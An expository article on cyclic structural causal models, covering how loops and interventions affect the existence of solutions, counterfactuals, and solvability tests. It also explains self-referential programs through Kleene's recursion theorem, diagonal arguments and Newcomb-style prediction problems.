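# Cyclic structural equations and self-referential programs under intervention

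## Structural equations, interventions and programs that model themselves

A structural causal model describes how the quantities in a system determine one another, using an equation for each quantity that gives its value as a function of others. These models descend from work in genetics, econometrics, electrical engineering and the social sciences, and statisticians use them to work out what would happen if someone intervened to change part of a system. In the best-understood models the equations have an order, so one can solve the first and compute the rest from it. Cyclic models have no such order because they contain loops, as when X depends on Y and Y depends on X. Feedback in markets, organisms and machines produces loops like this, and so does a computer program that chooses its output based on a prediction of that output. A loop of equations can have no solution, one solution or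 several, and intervening on one of the variables can change which of these holds.

### Equations, graphs and solutions

Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, define a model by its endogenous variables, its exogenous variables, a function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous ones. The equations explain the endogenous variables, while the exogenous variables come from outside the model and vary independently of one another. If x stands for all the endogenous values and e for all the exogenous ones, the equation for variable i is x_i = f_i(x, e). A solution assigns values to all the variables so that every equation holds at once. Since the exogenous values are random, a solution normally has a probability distribution.

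In a structural equation, causation runs from the right-hand side to the left, as Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, and many writers use the assignment sign ":=" instead of "=" as a reminder. The graph of a model shows the same direction, with one node per variable and an arrow from U to V whenever the equation for V really depends on U. A cycle is a path of arrows that leads back to its starting point, and a model without one is acyclic.

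Sjölander's running example is a puzzle about smoking. Some people carry a genetic lesion that makes them more likely to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Let G be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, let A be the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a day, and let Y be a score for cancer risk. With arbitrary coefficients, the equations might be:

- G = E_G
- A = 10·G + E_A
- Y = 20·G + A + E_Y

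For a person with exogenous values E_G = 1, E_A = 5 and E_Y = 2, the three equations, solved in order, give the unique values G = 1, A = 15 and Y = 37.

The same procedure works for every acyclic model. At least one endogenous variable has no endogenous variable feeding into it, because otherwise following the arrows backwards through the finite graph would eventually form a cycle. The exogenous values alone determine that variable. Once its value is substituted into the other equations, another variable depends only on known values. Each round determines exactly one value, so the model has exactly one solution. Bongers and colleagues prove the stronger result that in an acyclic model every subset of the equations has exactly one solution, whatever values the remaining variables take. They call this property unique solvability with respect to the subset.

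A perfect intervention, written do(A = 0), replaces the equation for A with the constant 0 and leaves every other equation as it was. For the person above it gives G = 1, A = 0 and Y = 22. The lesion is still there, because the equation for G has not changed. If E_A is never negative, anyone who smokes nothing of their own accord must have G = 0, so observing that someone smokes nothing is evidence about the lesion, while intervening to make them smoke nothing is not. Much of the argument between rival theories of rational choice is about this difference. For acyclic models, at least, there is still exactly one solution after an intervention, because intervening only removes arrows and so cannot create a cycle.

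### What a loop does to the solutions

A cyclic model with only two variables can have many solutions or none. Bongers and colleagues give the equations X = Y and Y = X, which hold whenever the two variables are equal, so any probability distribution over pairs of equal numbers is a valid distribution for the model. Changing the first equation to X = Y + 1 leaves no solution, because substituting the second equation into the first gives X = X + 1.

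Both results can be explained by going once around the loop, computing Y from a starting value of X and then a new X from that Y. This defines a function from X to X, and the solutions of the loop are its fixed points, the values it maps to themselves. In the first model the function returns every number unchanged, so every number is a solution, while in the second it adds one, so there is no solution.

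Intervening on Y cuts either loop. Under do(Y = 5) the first model has the single solution X = 5, Y = 5, and the second, which had none, acquires the solution X = 6, Y = 5. Interventions can also do the reverse. Consider a stripped-down version of another example from Bongers and colleagues:

- X = Z + W
- Z = −W
- W = X + 1

The response of Z exactly cancels the influence of W on X, so X = 0, W = 1 and Z = −1. Under do(Z = 1), Z no longer responds to W. The remaining equations, X = W + 1 and W = X + 1, together require X = X + 2, so the intervention removes the model's only solution.

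This is why an earlier paper, *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016), keeps solutions out of the definition of a model. If a model had to come with a solution, do(Z = 1) would sometimes produce something that was not a model. Under this definition, the intervention always makes sense as an operation on equations, whether or not the new equations have a solution.

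### Counterfactuals and the twin model

Interventions are used to predict what will happen if someone changes A. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a case that has already occurred, such as what this smoker's score would have been without the cigarettes. The usual device is the twin model, which contains two copies of every equation, one with the original variables and one with primed variables. Both copies use the same exogenous variables. The first copy describes the actual world and the second the imagined one, so the intervention is applied only to the second.

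For the smoker with G = 1, A = 15 and Y = 37, the first copy fixes the exogenous values at 1, 5 and 2. The second copy shares these values, so it describes the same person, and it gives Y′ = 22 under do(A′ = 0).

The method also works for cyclic models, as long as the equations have a unique solution. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) uses a model in which consumption C and income I depend on each other: C = 0.5·I + 1 + E_C and I = 0.4·C + 0.5 + E_I. A hypothetical fiscal reform multiplies the right-hand side of the income equation by 0.8 and adds 1. Unlike a perfect intervention, this leaves income dependent on consumption. Suppose a household has C = 2 and I = 1. The first copy of the equations gives E_C = 0.5 and E_I = −0.3. With those values, the second copy, which includes the reform, has one solution, in which income is about 1.95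 and consumption about 2.48.

Saha and colleagues also prove that the twin model agrees with Judea Pearl's older method, which infers the exogenous values from the observations, replaces the equation and solves again. Their proof assumes that every subset of the equations has exactly one solution. Without that assumption, the second copy may have several solutions or none, and then the equations alone do not determine what would have happened.

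The modeller also chooses what the two copies share. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes a related approach in which the modeller selects variables to be common to both worlds, and treats the choice as "a matter of imagination rather than science". This choice is seldom controversial for smokers, but it accounts for most of the dispute when someone else has already predicted an agent's behaviour, because the modeller has to decide whether the prediction stays fixed when the imagined action changes.

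### Feedback over time and simultaneous constraints

A loop in a diagram can represent a sequence of events or a set of conditions that must all hold together. A thermostat is an example of the first. The temperature at noon determines whether the heater runs, the heater changes the temperature at 12:01, and the process repeats. If the temperature at each minute has its own variable, the loop becomes a chain, which is acyclic and has exactly one solution. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) lists thermostats, predators and prey, and gene regulation as systems where feedback is the mechanism itself.

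The distinction affects how engineers compute their models. When a material cracks, damage lowers the stress while stress drives further damage. In *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026), the model can update the material in a single pass if the loop passes through at least one time step, but a loop within one time step generally needs a solver to find values that satisfy all the equations together.

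The two kinds are related, because simultaneous equations often describe the state in which a process in time settles. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2014) describes two ways to connect them. The first treats the equations as update rules, computing the values at time t + 1 from those at time t and letting t grow. The second starts from differential equations and writes down the conditions under which the variables stop changing. Quite different processes can lead to the same equations.

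However, the process may never reach a solution of the equations. For example, X = 2·Y and Y = X − 1 have the single solution X = 2, Y = 1. If the update rule starts at X = 3, the next values of X are 4, 6 and 10, and the distance from the solution doubles each time. In general, a linear loop with coefficients a and b has one solution whenever ab ≠ 1, but step-by-step adjustment converges only when ab lies strictly between −1 and 1, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out. In the standard model of rabbits and wolves that Mooij and colleagues discuss, the populations circle their equilibrium forever.

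Removing time from a model can also make an intervention ambiguous. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, uses the example of a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Once the water level is steady, three equations hold: outflow equals inflow; outflow equals the drain area times the square root of the pressure; and pressure equals depth times gravitational acceleration. Solving them in that order gives the outflow, the pressure and then the depth. But do(depth = d) is ambiguous, because none of the equations is marked as the one for depth. If the intervention replaces the third equation, the outflow still equals the inflow. If it replaces the first, as when someone keeps adding or removing water to hold the level at d, the outflow depends on d. Mooij therefore requires the modeller to specify which equation each intervention replaces. A structural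 causal model already assigns one equation to each variable, and whoever writes the model has to be able to defend that assignment.

### A program that depends on a prediction of its output

A program that uses a prediction of its own output can create a simultaneous loop. Let A be the program's output, either 0 or 1, and let P be a prediction of A. If the prediction is accurate, P = A. If the program takes P as an input, or computes P itself before deciding, then A = f(P), where f is the program's response function, the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. The two equations form a loop, and its solutions are the fixed points of f.

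A program that ignores P has a constant response function and exactly one solution. A copying program, with f(P) = P, has two, because a prediction of either 0 or 1 would come true. A defiant program, with f(P) = 1 − P, does the opposite of what is predicted, so no accurate prediction of it exists. These are the two-variable loops of Bongers and colleagues, with two possible values in place of the real numbers. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) already mentions programs that take a prediction of their own output as an input.

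P and A each take one value, once, and both equations must hold for that pair. The prediction comes before the action, but the loop is not feedback over time, because no second prediction and action follow. A thermostat that is wrong at noon can be right by one o'clock, whereas the program cannot correct a prediction that its own action proves wrong.

The equation P = A expresses the predictor's accuracy, not an influence running backwards from the action to the prediction. Something must explain that accuracy, and with programs the obvious explanation is the code. A predictor with a copy of the code can run it, and two runs of the same deterministic code on the same input give the same result.

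The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque one holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows all this but not what the prediction was.

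| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The case for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always find the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) assumes 99 per cent accuracy, at which one-boxers can expect 990,000 dollars and two-boxers 11,000. With these payoffs, any accuracy above 50.05 per cent puts one-boxers ahead. The case for taking both is that the contents are already fixed, and in either column of the table, taking both (the second row) yields 1,000 dollars more.

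Evidential decision theory supports the first argument because it evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one has performed it. Causal decision theory supports the second because it evaluates an act by the result of do(A = a), which leaves the prediction unchanged. Functional decision theory, a more recent alternative, evaluates interventions on the output of the decision procedure instead.

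In its usual form the problem contains no loop. In Sjölander's equations for it, the prediction and the act both depend on the agent's background and decision theory, and neither depends on the other. A loop appears when the agent's choice depends on the prediction. This happens if the agent sees the prediction before acting, and MacDermott and colleagues find that a graph of the decision and the prediction then inevitably contains a cycle. It can also happen if the agent tries to work out what the predictor must have concluded and acts on the answer.

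The predictor may have a similar problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that ordinary statistical patterns could make a predictor accurate enough for the two theories to recommend different choices, but that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. Neal argues that participants then could not tell whether they were real or simulated, so even causal decision theory would recommend taking one box. This argument depends on the contested view that an accurate simulation of a person's thinking has its own experiences. The narrower claim that very accurate prediction involves something close to running the chooser does not depend on that view, and it is the claim that matters for programs.

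The prisoner's dilemma puts two agents in this position at once. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. An agent who defects while the other cooperates gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each agent gets one more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. MacDermott and colleagues consider a version in which the two players can see that they have identical source code, so each agent's decision is strong evidence about the other's. If each player is instead a program that acts on an accurate prediction of the other, with response functions f and g, their actions A and B must satisfy A = f(B) and B = g(A).

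## A program that contains its own description

A program that predicts its own output, or passes its code to a predictor, needs access to that code. On an ordinary computer it could read its own file from the disk, but a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has only its rules and a tape that holds its input. A program can instead contain enough information to reconstruct its own text. It cannot contain a full literal copy, because that copy would have to include a copy of itself, and so on without end.

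### A program that prints itself

Suppose a programming language has a function fill(a, b), which takes the text a, puts the text b in quotation marks where a has a # sign, and returns the result. The following one-line program prints its own text:

```
t = "t = #; print(fill(t, t))"; print(fill(t, t))
```

The first instruction stores a template in t, which is a copy of the program with a # where the template itself should be. The second instruction replaces the # with the quoted template, which reproduces the original line character for character.

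The regress never starts because the template leaves out only itself, and the program already has the template in t. The template is 24 characters long and the program 49, so no text has to contain a copy of itself. Real self-printing programs have the same structure. *The Recursion Theorem* (Minea, 2019) shows one from a Turing Award lecture in which a long list of characters represents the body of the program, and the code prints first the list and then the body. If the language has no function like fill, the template can include a definition of fill. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) mentions a self-printing C program only 80 characters long.

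Instead of printing its text, the program can compute with it:

```
t = "t = #; e = fill(t, t); return g(e, x)"; e = fill(t, t); return g(e, x)
```

Here x is the program's input, and g is any computation with two inputs. The template also includes the code for g. After two instructions, e holds the program's complete text, and the program then returns g(e, x).

### Kleene's second recursion theorem

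The general result covers every programming language and every g. To state it, we give each program a number, for example by reading its text as one long numeral, and write φ_e for the function that program number e computes. This function is partial, meaning that it may have no value for some inputs, because the program may run forever. A ≃ B means that A and B have the same value or that neither has a value.

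The proof needs one tool, the s-m-n theorem, which provides a computable function S that builds an input into a program. If d is a program with two inputs, S(d, y) is a one-input program that behaves like d with y as its first input, so φ_S(d,y)(x) ≃ φ_d(y, x). In practice, S adds a line to the top of d that sets the first input to y.

Kleene's theorem states that for any computable g there is a program e such that φ_e(x) ≃ g(e, x) for every x. The function g may itself be partial. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, gives a proof in one line, which takes three steps when written out:

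1. The function that takes t and x to g(S(t, t), x) is computable, so some program d computes it: φ_d(t, x) ≃ g(S(t, t), x).
2. Let e = S(d, d), the program d with its own number built in as its first input.
3. Then φ_e(x) ≃ φ_d(d, x) ≃ g(S(d, d), x), and since S(d, d) is e, this is g(e, x).

This is the self-printing program in another notation. The function S does the work of fill, and d is the template.

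Kleene stated and proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short 1938 paper on notations for ordinal numbers. Moschovakis reports that when students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the property of S. The theorem depends on partial functions, and according to Kleene's *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981), the 1938 paper was the first in the field to use them explicitly.

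Many textbooks state the result as a fixed-point theorem. For any computable function f that turns programs into programs and always halts, there is a program n that behaves exactly like f(n). Fenner derives this from Kleene's version with a program that applies f to its own text and then runs the result on its input. The texts of n and f(n) may differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) points out that no number satisfies n = n + 1, yet some program computes the same function as the next program in the numbering. The fixed point here is a behaviour, whereas the fixed points of a loop of structural equations are values.

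Two programs can also have access to each other's text. Fenner proves a double recursion theorem, which goes back to Raymond Smullyan: for any two computations A and B, there are programs R and S such that R carries out A with both texts available, and S does the same for B. The construction uses two templates, and each program fills in both. So two programs playing a prisoner's dilemma can each access the other's source code without either text having to contain the other in full.

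### The defiant program and the limits of prediction

Let P be a computable predictor that takes a program e and an input x and returns 0 or 1 as its prediction of e's output on x. Kleene's theorem, applied to g(e, x) = 1 − P(e, x), gives a program e with φ_e(x) ≃ g(e, x). This program reconstructs its own text, runs P on that text and x, and returns the opposite of the prediction.

If the predictor returns 0, the program returns 1, and if the predictor returns 1, the program returns 0, so the prediction is wrong in both cases. A predictor might also have a third answer, such as "this program never halts". If g returns 1 when the prediction is 0 and 0 after any other answer, the prediction is still wrong. The only remaining possibility is that the predictor runs forever on e, in which case the program does too. So no computable predictor both halts on every program and is right about every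 program.

A predictor that always halts still fails even if it only has to be right about programs that halt. Because the predictor halts, the defiant program halts too, so the predictor is wrong about a program with a definite output. Always halting and never returning a wrong answer are each easy to achieve alone. A predictor that always returns 0 always halts, and a predictor that runs the program is never wrong when it returns an answer.

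The theorem's defiant program is built to defeat one particular predictor P, and a second predictor can get it right by running P and reversing the answer. The second predictor then has a defiant program of its own. If every program in question stops within a million steps, a predictor that runs each of them for a million steps is right about all of them. The defiant program for this predictor has to run the predictor before it can answer, so it takes more than a million steps and is not one of these programs. An agent can therefore reliably defy a predictor only if it has the resources to run that predictor, or if someone tells it the prediction.

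A defiant program and an accurate prediction are described by the equations A = 1 − P and P = A. The second equation fails when the predictor is an actual program that halts. The prediction P(e) depends only on the program's text e, and the action is A = 1 − P(e), so the model has no loop and exactly one solution. Suppose that P(e) = 0 and A = 1. Under the intervention do(A = 0), the text and the prediction stay the same, and the prediction now happens to be right. Rewriting the program to return 0 is a different change because it produces a new text e′, for which the predictor may give a different answer.

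Rice's theorem extends the argument from single outputs to any property that depends only on the function a program computes, such as whether it ever returns 1. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no computable test gives the right answer for every program. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* proves this with another defiant program. Suppose program a has the property and program b lacks it. By Kleene's theorem, some program runs the test on its own text, then behaves like b if the result is yes and like a if the result is no, so the test is wrong about that program.

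### Sentences that refer to themselves

Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves by the same method. In his 1931 proof of the incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel gave every formula a number, so that statements about formulas became statements about numbers. Let ⌜C⌝ be the number of the formula C. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula E(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence C such that the theory proves C ↔ E(⌜C⌝). C is therefore provably equivalent to the claim that its own number has the property E expresses.

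Yanofsky's proof uses a computable function D that takes the number of a formula B(x) to the number of the sentence B(⌜B(x)⌝), which applies the formula to its own number. The theory has to be strong enough to express D. Let G(x) be the formula E(D(x)), and let C be the sentence G(⌜G(x)⌝). By the definition of G, C is E(D(⌜G(x)⌝)). By the definition of D, D(⌜G(x)⌝) is the number of G(⌜G(x)⌝), which is C. So C is provably equivalent to E(⌜C⌝). C contains the number of the template G and instructions for computing its own number from that, but it does not contain its own number.

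Taking "x has no proof" for E gives Gödel's sentence, which is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. If the theory proved this sentence, it would also prove that a proof exists, and so would be inconsistent. Under an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, the theory cannot refute the sentence either.

Fenner reaches the same conclusion with a program. Let R search through all strings for a proof, in a given mathematical system, that R runs forever on empty input, and let R halt if it finds one. If the system contained such a proof, R would find it and halt, so the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only true statements, then, R runs forever, but the system cannot prove that it does. The system also cannot prove that R halts, since that is false. Programs that act on proofs about each other use the diagonal lemma in the same way.

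### Lawvere's theorem

The proofs about programs and sentences share a pattern, which the mathematician F. William Lawvere isolated in a 1969 paper. He stated the result in category theory, a general theory of mathematical structures and the maps between them. In *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint of that paper with a new commentary, Lawvere (2006) recalls that he aimed to "demystify" the work of Gödel and of Alfred Tarski, who showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences.

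Yanofsky restates the theorem using only sets and functions. Let T be a set of things, such as programs, that can be both descriptions and inputs, and let Y be a set of values. Let f(t, u) be the value that description u gives for input t. Suppose every function from T to Y has a description, meaning for each function h there is some u with h(t) = f(t, u) for all t. Then, by the theorem, every function α from Y to itself has a fixed point.

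To prove it, let h(t) = α(f(t, t)). By assumption h has a description u, so f(t, u) = α(f(t, t)) for every t. Setting t = u gives f(u, u) = α(f(u, u)), so f(u, u) is a fixed point of α.

The contrapositive is the diagonal argument. If some α has no fixed point, then the function h(t) = α(f(t, t)) has no description. The obvious choice of α is negation, which swaps 0 and 1.

Georg Cantor's theorem follows. Take any list S_0, S_1, S_2, … of sets of natural numbers, and let f(n, m) be 1 if n belongs to S_m and 0 otherwise. Negation has no fixed point, so 1 − f(n, n) is not a column of the table of f. It describes the set of all n that do not belong to S_n, so that set is missing from the list. Therefore no list contains every set of natural numbers.

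Suppose a program could always determine whether program u halts on input t, and let f(t, u) be 1 if u halts on t and 0 if it does not. Then someone could write a program that, on input t, computes f(t, t), halts if the answer is 0 and runs forever if the answer is 1. If u is the number of this program, then f(t, u) = 1 − f(t, t) for every t. Setting t = u gives f(u, u) = 1 − f(u, u), which is impossible because negation has no fixed point on 0 and 1. So no program can determine in every case whether another program halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the same program in its proof, but argues by cases.

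For plain sets, the theorem has little positive use. Yanofsky notes that any set with two or more elements has functions to itself without fixed points, so the assumption that every function has a description can hold only when Y has at most one element. The theorem is more useful when restricted to certain functions, such as the computable ones. The proof also requires a description only for the particular function h, not for every function. Kleene's theorem fits this pattern, with partial computable functions as the values.

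### When the output is undefined

Kleene's theorem provides a program for every g, including those that seem to require a contradiction. Let g(e, x) be "run program e on x and return the opposite of its output". The resulting program runs itself on x and returns the opposite of its own output. That output v would have to satisfy v = 1 − v, which neither 0 nor 1 does.

The program still exists, but it runs forever. It reconstructs its own text and runs it, and that run does the same, without end. The equation φ_e(x) ≃ 1 − φ_e(x) holds because neither side has a value. Fenner sets this as an exercise, together with the program that runs itself on its own input and returns the result. Any value v that this second program returned would only have to satisfy v = v, which both 0 and 1 do. But the program built by Kleene's method returns neither, because it also runs itself forever.

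| What the program does with its own text | Condition on its output v | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prints it | v is the text | It halts |
| Runs it and returns the result | v = v | It runs forever, although 0 and 1 also satisfy the condition |
| Runs it and returns the opposite | v = 1 − v | It runs forever |
| Gives it to a predictor P that always halts, and returns the opposite | v = 1 − P(e) | It halts, and the prediction is wrong |

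In Lawvere's terms, "undefined" acts as a third value that negation leaves unchanged, since negating an output that never arrives also gives no output. A third value does not always remove a paradox. Yanofsky discusses the strong liar, "this sentence is false or meaningless." If the sentence is meaningless, then it is true, so the corresponding negation turns "meaningless" into "true" and again has no fixed point. No program can compute a negation like this. To turn "undefined" into 0, a program would have to return 0 without waiting for the run to end, so it would return 0 however the run ended, and 0 would be a fixed point.

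A program's reference to its own text never causes the failure by itself. If g halts on every pair of inputs, then the program e that Kleene's theorem builds from g halts on every input x, because its output is g(e, x). The failure can occur only when g runs the text it receives, and even then it may not. Fenner gives a program that computes factorials by running itself. On input 0 it returns 1, and on any larger n it runs its own text on n − 1 and multiplies the result by n. Each run has a smaller input than the one before, so the runs end at input 0. If a program instead runs itself on the same input, the runs never end, and the program never reaches a solution even when its equation has one.

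## A linear feedback system under intervention

Bongers and colleagues ask how many solutions a causal model's equations have before and after an intervention, and leave aside whether any process reaches a solution.

A system of three linear equations shows much of what can happen. It comes from the preprint *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, where Bongers and colleagues use it to show that one intervention can remove a solution and a further one can restore it:

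- x1 = x2 + e1
- x2 = x1 + x3 + e2
- x3 = −x1 + e3

The exogenous values e1, e2 and e3 are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting e1 = 1 and e2 = e3 = 0 gives the earlier example in which Z cancelled the influence of W on X. The other calculations on this system are elementary algebra and do not come from the papers.

### One solution, and an intervention that removes it

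Substituting the equation for x1 into the equation for x2 gives x2 = x2 + e1 + x3 + e2. The x2 on each side cancels, which leaves x3 = −e1 − e2. The equation for x3 then gives x1 = e1 + e2 + e3, and the equation for x1 gives x2 = e2 + e3. So the system has exactly one solution for every draw of the exogenous values.

In the solution, x3 does not depend on e3, even though e3 appears only in the equation for x3. Adding 1 to the right-hand side of that equation raises x1 and x2 by 1 each and leaves x3 unchanged. This happens because x1 and x2 each depend on the other with a coefficient of 1. Anything added along their loop returns in full, so their equations can both hold only if x3 cancels e1 + e2 exactly. Since x3 depends on x1, x1 must take the one value that produces this cancellation.

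The intervention do(x3 = 1) removes the response, as do(Z = 1) did. The remaining equations, x1 = x2 + e1 and x2 = x1 + 1 + e2, together require e1 + e2 = −1. If that held, every value of x1 would give a solution. But the sum of two normal draws equals any given number with probability zero, so there is almost surely no solution. The same is true of do(x3 = c) for any other c, because a solution requires c to be exactly the value x3 would have had without the intervention.

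A further intervention do(x2 = 1) breaks the loop between x1 and x2 and gives the single solution x1 = 1 + e1, x2 = 1, x3 = 1. Intervening on x1 or x2 alone also leaves a unique solution. Under do(x1 = c), x3 = −c + e3 and x2 = e2 + e3, so x2 does not depend on c. This is because the direct effect of x1 on x2 cancels its effect through x3.

### Solving part of a model

An intervention on x3 fails because of the two equations it leaves in place, so we should check whether part of a model has solutions when the rest is held fixed. In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers and colleagues treat a subset O of the variables as a subsystem. Its inputs are the exogenous values and the variables outside O that feed into it, and its outputs are the values of the variables in O.

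The model is solvable with respect to O if some function g turns the inputs into outputs that satisfy the equations for O. Formally, for almost every e and for all x,

x_O = g(inputs) ⇒ x_O = f_O(x, e).

It is uniquely solvable with respect to O if the implication holds in both directions, so that the output of g is the only solution to the equations. "Almost every e" means all exogenous values except a set with probability zero. The function g must also be measurable, which roughly means that its outputs have well-defined probabilities.

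The preprint illustrates the difference with the equations x1 = x2 − x2² + e1² and x2 = x1. Substitution gives x1² = e1², so |e1| and −|e1| are both solution functions, and the pair is solvable but not uniquely. If the first equation is instead x1 = x2 + e1², a solution exists only when e1 = 0, so the pair is not solvable.

Bongers and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent for a whole model: it has a solution as a set of random variables; its equations have a solution for almost every e; and it is solvable in the sense just defined. The difficult step is choosing a solution for each e so that the choices form a single measurable function, for which they use a measurable selection theorem. They also show that a solution need not be a function of e. The equation x = x − x² + 1 has the solutions 1 and −1. A random variable that is 1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise also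 satisfies it, although nothing in the model determines the 0.3. When a model has several solutions, its equations do not fix their probabilities, so a modeller needs a further rule to choose them.

The uniqueness theorem also applies to subsets of the variables. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a subset O if and only if, for almost every e and every setting of the variables outside O, the equations for O have exactly one solution. If this holds for the set of all variables, all solutions of the model have the same probability distribution. In the feedback system, x1 is normal with variance 3, and x2 and x3 are normal with variance 2.

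The condition covers every setting, including those that never occur without intervention. The subset {x1, x2} fails the condition. For given exogenous values, its two equations have no solution unless x3 = −e1 − e2, in which case they have infinitely many. The full system still has exactly one solution, because only one of these also satisfies the equation for x3.

So a whole model can have a unique solution when one of its parts does not. The parts can also each have a unique solution when the whole has none. In the loop X = Y + 1 and Y = X, each equation has exactly one solution for its own variable, but the two have no solution together. This can happen even when the parts overlap. Bongers and colleagues give a model in which the equations for x1 and x2 force x2 to be 1 and those for x2 and x3 force it to be −1. Each pair is uniquely solvable, but all three equations together have no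 solution.

### The matrix test

For linear models there is a mechanical test. Let B be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of xj in the equation for xi, and let I be the identity matrix. To test a subset, keep only its rows and columns. The equations then become (I − B) times the unknown values equals the inputs, so they have exactly one solution for every input if and only if I − B is invertible, meaning that its determinant is not zero. For the feedback system,

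```
          1  −1   0
I − B =  −1   1  −1
          1   0   1
```

| Variables left free | Determinant | Intervention that leaves them free | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | none | one |
| x2, x3 | 1 | do(x1 = c) | one |
| x1, x3 | 1 | do(x2 = c) | one |
| x1, x2 | 0 | do(x3 = c) | almost surely none |
| any one variable | 1 | fixing the other two | one |

The loops in the graph explain the zero. Going from x1 to x2 and back multiplies a change by 1 · 1 = 1, and going from x1 to x3 to x2 and back to x1 multiplies it by −1. The determinant for the whole system is 1 − 1 − (−1) = 1. Fixing x3 cuts the longer loop, which leaves a determinant of 1 − 1 = 0.

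If the determinant is zero, the system has either no solution or infinitely many. Bongers and colleagues distinguish these cases with a second matrix condition, which tests whether the inputs lie in the range of I − B. For {x1, x2}, this condition again reduces to e1 + e2 = −x3.

They also mention that I − B is invertible if every eigenvalue of B is less than 1 in absolute value. Its inverse is then the sum I + B + B² + …, in which each power adds the influence along paths one arrow longer. Step-by-step updating converges under the same condition. The feedback system has an eigenvalue of about −1.32, so updating does not generally reach its unique solution. The same is true of the loop X = 2·Y and Y = X − 1.

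### Variables that depend on themselves

The smallest possible loop is a self-cycle, an arrow from a variable to itself. Bongers and colleagues prove that a variable has a self-cycle exactly when the model is not uniquely solvable with respect to that variable alone. A variable can therefore appear on the right-hand side of its own equation without having a self-cycle. For example, x = −x + e1 + e2 has the single solution x = (e1 + e2)/2, so it describes an ordinary dependence on e1 and e2. In a linear model, a variable has a self-cycle exactly when its coefficient on the right-hand side of its own equation is 1.

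Self-cycles can be useful for modeling equilibrium. In a textbook market, demand D and supply S depend on the price P through D = β_D·P + E_D and S = β_S·P + E_S, where β_D is negative and β_S positive. The price stops moving when demand equals supply. Bongers and colleagues write this as P = P + (D − S), which holds at any price if D = S and at no price otherwise. This equation alone doesn't determine P, but the three equations together have one solution. Thomas Richardson and James Robins had argued that no structural causal model could represent this market. Bongers and colleagues answer that one can if it may contain self-cycles.

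The model also gives sensible counterfactuals. If supply was fixed at s and the price was p, then fixing supply at s′ instead would have made the price p + (s′ − s)/β_D. With β_D = −2, four extra units of supply lower the price by 2. Fixing demand and supply at different values leaves no solution, since no price can balance them.

### Hiding variables

Modellers often want to drop some variables from a model. If the model is uniquely solvable with respect to those variables, one can solve for them and substitute the result into the remaining equations. Bongers and colleagues call this marginalization, and prove that the smaller model agrees with the original on every observation, intervention and counterfactual that involves only the remaining variables.

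Hiding x3 in the feedback system gives x2 = e2 + e3 and x1 = x2 + e1, which removes the loop. This acyclic model is correct for every intervention on x1 and x2, but it does not show that the larger system breaks down when someone holds x3 fixed. Hiding x2 instead gives x1 = x1 + x3 + e1 + e2, which has a self-cycle at x1 that the original model did not have.

x1 and x2 cannot be hidden together, because any model of x3 alone has a solution after do(x3 = 1), namely x3 = 1, whereas the original model has none. Bongers and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is not solvable with respect to a subset of its variables, no model of the remaining variables gives the same results under all interventions.

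### Which interventions leave a solution

Suppose an intervention fixes only variables outside O, including every one that feeds into O. If the original model is uniquely solvable with respect to O, then after the intervention the variables in O and the fixed variables together have exactly one solution. In particular, the whole model has exactly one solution after an intervention whenever the original model is uniquely solvable with respect to the variables the intervention does not fix. The table for the feedback system follows from this rule.

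The condition guarantees a unique solution for every value to which someone might set the fixed variables. A particular value may work without it. Bongers and colleagues give a two-variable model whose equations amount to these conditions:

- x2 = x1² + 1
- x2 = 1 if x1 = 0, and x2 = x2 + 1 otherwise

Its only solution is x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Under do(x1 = c) there is one solution if c = 0 and none otherwise. Under do(x2 = c) the first condition requires x1² = c − 1, which has two solutions if c > 1, one if c = 1 and none if c < 1. So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a linear model it is also necessary, because the determinant does not depend on the value chosen.

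Cases like these are why Bongers and colleagues define a model without including its solutions. A common definition, found in Pearl's textbook, requires the equations to have a unique solution, and some earlier authors allowed interventions only on certain variables.

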